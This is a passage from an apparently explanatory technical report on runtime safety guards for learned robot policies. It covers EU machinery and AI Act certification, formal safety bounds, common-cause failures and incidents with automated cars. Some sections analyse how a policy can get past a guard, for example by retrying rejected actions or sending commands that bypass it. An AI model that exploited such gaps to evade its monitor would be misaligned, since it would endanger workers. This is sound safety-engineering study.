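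Analysis can also replace one broad claim about a fixed-rule guard with several narrow ones. To show that an arm never crosses a boundary, engineers can prove that the rule is correct if the measured position is accurate to within 2 millimetres, the brakes respond within 50 milliseconds, and the arm decelerates by at least 2 m/s². (These values are invented.) They can then test each assumption. If the arm reaches that deceleration in all of 300 stops with the heaviest load in the least favourable posture, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such stops would fall short. The result also applies to lighter loads in the same posture, because they don't make the arm harder to stop.

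Learned components allow less of this. An engineer can check whether the training data include gloves of every colour used in the factory, and TR 5469 includes a method for analysing what can go wrong during training, but neither gives a failure rate. ISO/IEC warn that a model trained on common cases may fit rare but real ones less well, and those are where an injury is likely.

Analyzing the system around the learned part may be most useful. If a learned score can trigger stops but not release them, the engineer can prove that a wrong score doesn't disable the light curtain. The score then doesn't need its own failure rate, although someone still has to check that the additional stops are safe.

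### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, whether a guard counts towards certification also determines who has to assess it. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Under the new definitions, software can be a safety component, and a safety function is one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

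A manufacturer who wants a guard to count in the risk assessment therefore makes it a safety function. If the guard uses machine learning, an outside body may have to assess it. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that require third-party assessment. Two of them concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures safety functions, one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine.

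When a system is built into a robot, the outside assessment covers only that system. A robot maker who buys a learned safety component that has already passed assessment doesn't need another assessment just because they install it. A policy that performs no safety function falls into neither category, no matter how much it learns.

The assessment must come from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a member state for this work. Machinery Expert Group (2026), draft minutes of an April meeting of EU experts, confirms that this is obligatory for everything in the stricter part of the list. For products in the other part, manufacturers can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Commission can move categories between the two parts. Since a lack of standards is one reason for strict treatment, better standards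 for learned safety functions could eventually allow self-declaration.

### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Most learned models in machines stop changing once training ends. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether a notified body must assess a safety function that uses a frozen model.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that a frozen network still counts as evolving, because it evolved during training and its behaviour remains hard to predict afterwards. Intertek sells certification and AI assurance, so it would gain business from this broad interpretation, but the explanatory recitals at the start of the regulation offer some support. In recital 54, the European Union justifies strict treatment by citing features such as opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen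 network has both.

The narrow reading relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. A frozen model does not evolve by itself, and recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving". Recital 32 also refers to risks arising during a product's lifecycle from an intended evolution of its behaviour, which suggests change after the sale. However, the exemption in recital 55 also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and it is debatable whether a trained network is "programmed" in this sense.

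The wording fits the narrow reading somewhat better, but the stated reasons fit the broad one, so a manufacturer can't safely rely on either. Some products also don't fit clearly under either reading. For example, a fleet of robots might send its recordings to the manufacturer and receive a retrained hand detector every month. Each version is frozen, but the safety function keeps changing in response to the fleet's recordings.

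Official guidance has not settled whether a frozen model in a safety function needs assessment by a notified body. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. One covers cybersecurity and parts of the rules on control systems, but none covers AI-supported safety functions. In October, the editors had not yet agreed on the draft on those functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding in any case. A manufacturer who uses a frozen model in a safety function and skips the notified body therefore risks selling the machine without a required assessment.

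### Duties without a notified body

The regulation still applies to a learned policy that avoids third-party assessment. Errors in any control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. If a control system has self-evolving behaviour and its design allows varying levels of autonomy, it must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". A certified position limit can enforce the movement space. The task is harder to enforce if the robot accepts any spoken instruction, but a guard that checks each instruction against an approved list could help.

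The risk assessment should cover updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. An update counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain additional protection necessary. If the manufacturer plans monthly retraining of the packing policy, and the existing stops and limits keep people safe whatever the policy outputs, the new versions should not count as substantial modifications. These conventional functions therefore make it easier to update the policy without repeating the conformity assessment. If a customer instead retrains the policy to pack kitchen knives and has to add a fence with a new interlock, the customer may have to repeat the assessment.

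The regulation also requires the machine to allow a log of uploaded safety software versions for five years. For self-evolving systems, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. A guard's log could supply some of these records if it includes the versions and inputs behind each decision as well as the alarms.

### The AI Act after the 2026 omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a listed product and that product requires third-party assessment. The Act's high-risk rules were to apply directly to machinery, so the maker of a robot with a learned safety function would have had to follow both the Act and machinery law.

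The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving machinery to a different section of the list. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI systems that are high-risk because of their role in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

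According to IBF Solutions, a connection to the Machinery Regulation alone no longer makes AI systems in machinery subject to the high-risk requirements. This is correct for the direct duties, but the systems are still classified as high-risk, and similar duties will return through the Machinery Regulation. For about eighteen months after January 2027, a learned safety function may therefore need a notified body even though the specific AI requirements do not yet have to apply.

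The dispute over whether a frozen model is "self-evolving" also affects hand detectors. If a frozen detector is not self-evolving, its machine may not need third-party assessment by a notified body. The detector would then not be high-risk on that ground either, so it could also be exempt from the future AI requirements.

The omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component performs a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance. A policy that packs bottles would normally fall under automation, while a guard meant to prevent injuries would not.

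The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, and a policy that can drive an arm into a worker might qualify. A manufacturer could argue that certified stops prevent the harm whatever the policy does. If the authorities accepted this argument, the stops would exempt the policy from legal requirements as well as technical ones.

### The position in the United States

ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American industrial robot standard, adopts both parts of ISO 10218:2025, so a guard must meet the same technical requirements as in Europe, including the default performance levels. The standard is voluntary, but OSHA can refer to it when judging whether an employer has protected workers from a recognised hazard.

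The US has no federal equivalent of the EU's compulsory third-party assessment of learned safety functions. An American integrator can count a learned guard as a protective measure without asking a notified body, but would have to defend that decision after an accident. The integrator would still lack the 3 million hours of evidence.

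## The risk that remains

Some risk remains even when the packing cell has every layer described so far: a light curtain with a certified stop, a guard on the policy, and a supervisor who can pause the arm. The company has to decide whether to accept that risk. An estimate of the risk is of little use if it becomes invalid every time developers retrain the policy.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out when a safety guarantee can still hold after such changes. Their paper, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, is a theoretical draft without peer review or experiments. They call whatever proposes the actions a "generator", which at the bin is the learned policy.

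### A bound that holds for any policy

Before each decision, the guard in this theory draws up a set of actions that it certifies as safe in the current state. If the policy proposes an action from the set, the robot carries it out, and otherwise the backup controller takes over. An action counts as safe if it breaks no constraint and leaves the backup able to recover. Over a run of $T$ decisions,

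$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\alpha_t + \eta$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ caps the chance that the certified set at decision $t$ contains an unsafe action, and $\eta$ caps the chance that the engineers' design-time safety argument fails, for example because the brakes are weaker than they assumed. So the chance of a violation is at most the chance of certifying an unsafe action, summed over decisions, plus the chance that the design-time argument is wrong.

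The formula has no term for the policy, so the bound holds even if someone designed the policy to defeat the guard and gave it access to the true state of the world. A bad policy triggers the backup more often and packs fewer bottles, but it doesn't raise the bound. Developers could therefore retrain the policy every week without repeating the safety argument, as long as they don't change the state estimate, the guard's calculation or the backup.

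One condition is that no command may bypass the guard. A remote-control mode or debugging port that writes directly to the robot controller breaks this condition. So does a rule that skips the check whenever the policy reports high confidence, because the guard would then never check a policy that always reports high confidence. The guard may still use the policy's suggestions to remove actions from the certified set, since removing actions cannot add an uncertified one.

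At the design stage, the engineers must also show that the backup keeps the robot safe starting from any state in which the guard might switch to it. Their estimate of $\eta$ must hold for every policy, not just the current one.

A guard that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. To keep the summed probability of certifying an unsafe action below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, the average probability per decision would have to stay below 3×10⁻¹¹, which nobody can demonstrate by testing.

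Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only in the state estimate. The guard maintains a region of possible states that contains the true state throughout the run, except with a small probability $\Gamma$. It then certifies only actions that are safe for every state in the region. If this step is deterministic, it adds no statistical risk and the bound shrinks to $\Gamma + \eta$. PACS, the path-consistent filter, similarly computes every place a person could occupy.

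Engineers can easily make the region too small. If they build it from 13 separate 95% intervals with independent errors, all 13 hold at once only 51% of the time. The region also has to be valid whichever policy is running. Conformal thresholds don't ensure this by themselves, because engineers calibrate them on runs of one policy.

At the bin, the glove affects the calculation through $\Gamma$. If the camera network misses one reach in 1,000 and the worker reaches in four times an hour, the region will leave out the worker's hand at least once in about 3% of eight-hour shifts. The theorem does not lower that figure, but it shows that the figure comes from the hand detector's errors, so retraining the policy will not change it.

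### Repeated attempts

Many guards don't certify a set. They check one proposed action at a time, with a threshold that lets through, say, 5% of unsafe actions. That 5% no longer describes the guard if the policy can try again after a rejection. With independent errors, the chance that at least one of $k$ unsafe proposals passes is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The policy doesn't have to be devious, because each new attempt gives the guard another chance to make a mistake.

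Sampling several actions and checking them is an established technique. *ReAP* (2026), a paper on predicting the risk of a robot's actions, cites RoboMonkey, a 2025 method that does this for VLAs. The question-asking system by Yuan and colleagues also starts from ten proposals.

How fast the error grows depends on how often the guard's mistakes coincide. Over ten attempts, it stays at 5% if they always coincide and reaches 50%, the worst case, if they never do. The glove is closer to the first case because once the guard has classified it as a bag, it passes every grasp on it, so a single attempt is enough.

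The growth also matters less when most proposals are safe. If 90% of them are, and the guard passes 95% of safe actions and 5% of unsafe ones, then only about 0.6% of the actions that pass are unsafe. Retrying is most dangerous when the policy has no safe option and the arm most needs to stop, for instance when the worker's hand lies across the only bottle left in the bin.

Choosing repeatedly from a certified set doesn't raise the risk, because the set contains no unsafe actions. An engineer who has only a single-action check can limit the attempts and tighten the threshold. To keep the total chance of passing an unsafe action to 5% over ten attempts, each check may pass at most 0.5% of unsafe actions, and the backup takes over after the tenth rejection. The limit has to cover the whole situation, because the chance of error grows again if the policy gets ten more attempts a tenth of a second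 later.

### When two scenes look alike

A guard can keep $\bar\alpha$ small only if its sensors distinguish dangerous scenes from harmless ones. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on this. Consider a firm grasp on a grey object, which is safe if the object is a bag and unsafe if it is a gloved hand. For any guard,

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

where $\bar\alpha$ limits the chance of certifying an unsafe action when the object is a hand, and $\beta$ limits the chance of refusing the grasp when it is a bag. $\delta$ measures how much the sensor data from the two scenes differ, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap.

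The guard decides from its data alone, so its approval rates in the two scenes can't differ by more than the distributions of that data do. If it approves at least $1-\beta$ of the grasps on bags, it must approve at least $1-\beta-\delta$ of the grasps on hands.

Suppose the company needs the guard to approve 95% of grasps on bags. If the data for bags and hands are identical, the guard also approves at least 95% of grasps on hands. With $\delta = 0.5$ the minimum is 45%, and with $\delta = 0.9$ it is 5%. When two scenes look alike but need different decisions, no guard can be both reliable and useful. Neither a larger model nor more images from a camera that records both objects the same way will change this. A thermal camera might help, unless the glove is thick enough to hide the hand's warmth.

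The limit applies to guards that try to tell the dangerous scene from the safe one while the robot is running. Engineers can avoid having to tell them apart. Workspace guarding has always done this by excluding the dangerous scene in advance, as the light curtain does by stopping the arm before a hand reaches the gripper. Force limiting has always done it by restricting the robot to actions that are safe in both scenes, such as a grip too weak to injure a hand. If no action is safe in both, the backup has to take over.

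### A combined estimate

The theorem covers a single guard through which every command passes. The packing cell also has a certified stop, which acts on the drives through a separate chain. Wan and colleagues say the accounting needs reworking for several gates on different channels. A rough calculation with invented figures at least indicates which numbers matter.

Suppose that once in 100 hours the policy begins a motion that would injure somebody within reach if nothing stopped it. The guard misses 10% of these motions. The certified stop is unavailable 6 times in a million.

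| Layers | Dangerous motions that get through, per hour | One in about |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 10⁻³ | 6 weeks |
| Certified stop alone | 6×10⁻⁸ | 1,900 years |
| Both, failing independently | 6×10⁻⁹ | 19,000 years |
| Both, if one dangerous motion in 1,000 defeats both | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

In the last row, the motions that defeat both layers account for almost the entire rate and contribute about 1,700 times as much as the independent failures. A company with 1,000 such cells would have an uncontrolled dangerous motion about every four days.

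In that case, the guard lowers the rate by only half a percent, from 1.006×10⁻⁵ to 1.0006×10⁻⁵ per hour. Cutting the guard's misses from 10% to 1% would barely change the rate, but halving the number of motions that defeat both layers would halve it.

The stop fails only 6 times in a million, while one motion in 1,000 gets past both layers, because the smaller figure counts only breakdowns. It excludes cases where the stop works properly but doesn't protect the worker, such as when somebody has mounted the curtain too close to the arm or the worker reaches over the top of it. The smaller figure could come from a stop chain that develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 1.5×10⁻⁷ per hour and that engineers test every 80 hours, so that a fault stays hidden for 40 hours on average. If they tested it only every six months, the stop would be unavailable about 330 times in a million.

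The result therefore depends most on the least certain number in the calculation, which is how often the guard and the stop in a particular cell will fail together. An engineer can look up failure rates for relays, but no table lists this rate.

### How several layers fail together

For redundant hardware, engineers estimate common-cause failure with the beta factor (unrelated to the $\beta$ above), which is the share of a component's failures that disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of about 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. Suppose two channels each fail on one demand in 10,000. If they are independent, both fail on one demand in 100 million. With a beta factor of 5%, both fail on about 5 demands in a million, 500 times as often.

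The method assumes channels of the same kind, so an engineer can't simply apply the 5% figure to a guard and a light curtain. It also describes equipment that breaks, and components that misjudge a situation can be more likely to fail together than components that break.

In a classic 1986 software experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same program without contact with each other. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), testing found errors in 24 of the programs, and the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. People who work independently still find the same parts of a problem hard. Programs written by AI models also have correlated errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues that covered twelve models and 224 problems. Combining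 five programs by majority vote achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

The same applies to object-detection networks. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) used images from a driving simulator to measure how much several detectors' errors overlap. Suppose two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Depending on the voting rule, the pair reports either the person alone or the person and the bicycle, but no rule can recover the dog. Similarly, if one detector misses a hand in a grey glove, adding two more won't help if they miss it too.

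A shared camera links the policy to its guard more directly. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) interrupted the camera images of two simulated VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T, by either blacking out the image or freezing it at the last frame. When the wrist camera froze, the robot's commands kept almost exactly their normal direction for the first 20 steps, about a second. Between steps 50 and 79, their direction was almost unrelated to the normal one.

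A guard that looks for odd commands would therefore have little to detect in that first second. If it uses the same frozen image, it also cannot detect a hand that has just arrived. The policies rarely completed the task with either a frozen or a black image, but the frozen image had worse consequences. When the fault began at the start of the run, π0.5 pressed on something with more than 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps in 36% of runs with the frozen wrist camera image, and in none with the black one.

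Task success can hide the damage as well. On a real arm with a blacked-out scene camera, π0.5 completed the task in nine of ten runs, but in two of the nine it touched objects it should have left alone. (The real arm did not consistently come closer to its joint limits when the image froze, as the simulated arm had.)

Other shared elements can affect the certified stop too. The table gives examples for the packing cell.

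| Shared element | What goes wrong | Layers affected | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The image freezes or the lens gets dirty | Policy and guard | A separate sensor, preferably of another type |
| Clock | Old images carry new time stamps | Policy and guard | A check that the image changes when the arm moves |
| Power supply | An overvoltage damages both computers | Guard and stop | Separate supplies with voltage monitoring |
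| Training data | The examples include no grey gloves | Policy and guard | Data from separate teams and sites |
| Maintenance | A technician overrides the curtain and covers the camera, then forgets both | Guard and stop | A test of each layer before restart |
| Calibration | Both layers rely on the same wrong stopping time | Guard and stop | Two separate measurements |

The calibration error in the last row is easy to make. Suppose engineers measured the 400-millisecond stopping time with an empty gripper, and the arm needs 600 milliseconds with a full crate. The light curtain should then be 1,088 millimetres from the hazard, but it is only 768 millimetres away. The guard's braking model contains the same error. Both layers trigger as designed, but the robot stops too late and the crate hits the worker's arm.

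A plain power cut is less of a problem, because it stops the arm anyway.

### Separation and diversity

Separation means giving each layer its own sensors, computers, power and staff. It protects against damage spreading from one layer to another, but if a detector misses a glove, a separate copy of that detector will miss it too. Diversity means using different methods, so that when one fails on a scene, the other is less likely to fail as well.

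Car makers have taken redundancy further than most robot makers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes an emergency braking system with radar, camera and lidar channels, each trained on separate data. The car brakes if at least two channels request it. The design is a simplified version of one in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives without constant supervision under limited conditions.

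If each of the three channels independently missed 1% of obstacles, at least two would miss the same obstacle only 0.03% of the time. But if all three also missed one obstacle in 1,000 for a shared reason, the figure would rise to 0.13%. Such obstacles exist, since radar and lidar both sometimes fail to separate a stationary object from its background. According to the framework, using sensors that work on different principles can reduce these shared causes of failure but not eliminate them, so engineers have to include the dependence between channels in their risk model.

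The cause of a failure can also make the backup fail. In another example from the framework, a car detects that its steering has failed and tries to brake to a stop, but the slippery road that caused the steering failure also keeps the brakes from working properly. At the bin, oil on a crate could make it slip in the gripper and also slide off the surface where the backup tries to set it down.

Companies have a strong incentive to assume that subsystems fail independently because it saves so much testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues for combining independently engineered subsystems that use different technologies. To support an error rate of one in a billion, each subsystem would need on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), engineers may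 claim this saving only if the subsystems share no failure modes. They must demonstrate this or else model the dependence.

One inexpensive form of diversity for a robot arm is to compare the camera with the joint sensors. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that checks whether the motion in the image matches the motion of the joints. If the joints have turned but the image hasn't changed, the image is stale. When reliable recovery is impossible, the guard starts a limited shutdown procedure. The guard raised task success by 9.8 percentage points when images arrived late. The comparison would catch the frozen camera in the tests by Suh and colleagues, but not the glove, which moves and looks as it should in an up-to-date image.

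Improving a safety layer can also make it less independent of the learned system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) examines a design in which the safety layer uses some of the learned system's outputs. Engineers can then no longer assume that the safety layer is free of faults, and the guarantee depends on a separate proof that an error in the learned system can't spread through those outputs.

### What no layer was specified to catch

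In Or's description, silent failures include actions that turn out well but that the system authorised on too little evidence. For example, a robot fails silently if it drives round a blind corner with no evidence that the way is clear, even if it meets nobody.

Or's warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres to stop but can rely on only 0.8 metres of free space. It can keep moving if it slows to 1.0 m/s, where its stopping distance would be 0.76 metres. To choose that speed, the guard has to calculate with the distance it can verify, not the distance on the map. He proposes testing each action against every state that the evidence allows, a set much like the region that Wan and colleagues use. As the evidence gets older or the view gets worse, this set grows and fewer actions pass.

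Such a check exists only if somebody specified it. The instruction filter and the low-level controller in Or's example both work correctly, but neither is meant to check how old the map is. The gap is between the layers, so testing each layer separately doesn't reveal it. In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) describe failures that arise from interactions between modules as one of the field's main problems. They suggest that robots should monitor the assumptions behind their own safety rules, but this is a research agenda with no results yet.

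Negri gives several hazards for mobile robots in which no part has failed. These are scenarios from his safety analysis, not measurements:

- Staff wear yellow vests that the training images did not include.
- The colour of the warehouse lighting shifts over three months, and the accuracy of the robot's perception drops from 98.2% to 91.7%.
- A site runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds.

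The lighting change would more than quadruple the error rate, but so gradually that no single day looks unusual. The extra delay lets a robot at 2 m/s travel another 0.32 metres before it reacts. Adding robots may look like a purely commercial decision, and whoever makes it may not know that it affects the stopping distance.

Developers of guards also have difficulty listing every possible failure. Sentinel checks for erratic behaviour and lack of progress, but according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), these categories may not cover every failure. Neither category covers a robot that packs bottles quickly and steadily while its elbow pushes a stool into the walkway.

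### Risks that the guard creates

Unneeded pauses have side effects. *FRAMES* (2026) tested a monitor on a humanoid that handles boxes. The monitor caught 48 of 50 failures but also rejected 4 of 50 successful runs, and it labelled three safe approaches as collisions because the hands looked close to the box. In a factory, somebody might have to go to the robot after each rejection.

A guard that pauses the robot can increase the exposure it is supposed to reduce. Suppose a worker reaches into the bin twice an hour to clear jams, and the guard adds three pauses an hour that each require the worker to reach in again. The worker is now exposed more than once every 15 minutes, which ISO 13849-1 counts as frequent. The certified stop may then need a higher performance level than it did without the guard. A designer can avoid this by letting workers resolve most pauses from outside the cell.

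People who tire of false alarms may switch the guard off. If it is off for 2% of the working time, the share of dangerous motions it misses rises from 10% to 11.8% for a weak guard, but from 0.1% to 2.1% for a strong one, which is 21 times its tested rate. The better the guard, the more its real performance depends on how often people bypass it. People may also bypass it mainly when the scene is unusual and alarms are frequent, so the true miss rate could be higher. An override that expires after a few minutes and is logged at least makes the problem visible.

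A company may also use the guard to justify a faster robot. Under the simple contact model used for force limits, an arm moving at 0.23 m/s presses on a trapped hand with about 140 newtons, the limit for a finger. If a guard prevents nine out of ten such contacts and the company therefore doubles the speed, each remaining contact reaches about 280 newtons, twice the limit. Raising the speed of Or's warehouse robot from 1.2 to 2.0 m/s also lengthens its stopping distance from 0.95 to 1.95 metres.

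Measures that make a policy more robust can have a similar effect. Suh and colleagues trained policies with blacked-out images and, separately, replaced faulty image data during operation. Both methods raised task success in some conditions but could also increase unintended contact or disturb more surrounding objects. A policy that keeps operating without a working camera has more time to hit something than one that stops.

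### Incidents

Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of robot accidents in general by Zuo and colleagues (2025), in which unexpected activation accounted for over 60% of 303 human–robot incidents. Guards could cause more accidents of this kind. When an uncertainty score recovers and the arm restarts by itself, a worker who mistook the pause for a stop experiences an unexpected activation. The guard should therefore never restart the arm while somebody may be within reach, and the certified reset has to enforce this.

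The closest parallels that have been investigated in detail involve automated cars. Or discusses three cases, none involving a VLA. In 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The investigators criticised the company's risk assessment and its failure to guard against complacency in the safety driver. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Both changes weakened protective layers, and the driver Uber relied on was looking at her phone.

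In 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars after one of them hit a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path by another vehicle. The car stopped, then pulled over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over was the system's safe state, but it was the wrong response here because the system had misclassified the collision. The same year, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles in the US because Autopilot's controls were not sufficient to prevent driver misuse.

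None of these sources gives an injury rate for robots that combine a learned policy with a runtime guard, though injuries may have happened. The studies of guards count task failures, constraint violations and collisions in laboratories, mostly over tens or hundreds of runs, and the general accident figures don't show which robots had a guard.

Even a good injury register would be slow to reveal a problem. At 10⁻⁵ uncontrolled dangerous motions per hour, 100 cells would have one about every six weeks, and most would hurt nobody because nobody was within reach. Near misses would provide evidence sooner. Whenever the light curtain stops the arm, the company could check whether the guard had already detected the danger, which would measure the guard's misses in real use. To find dangerous motions that neither layer stops, the company would need a recorder that uses neither the guard's camera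 nor the curtain's beams, and someone to review the recordings even when no alarm has sounded.
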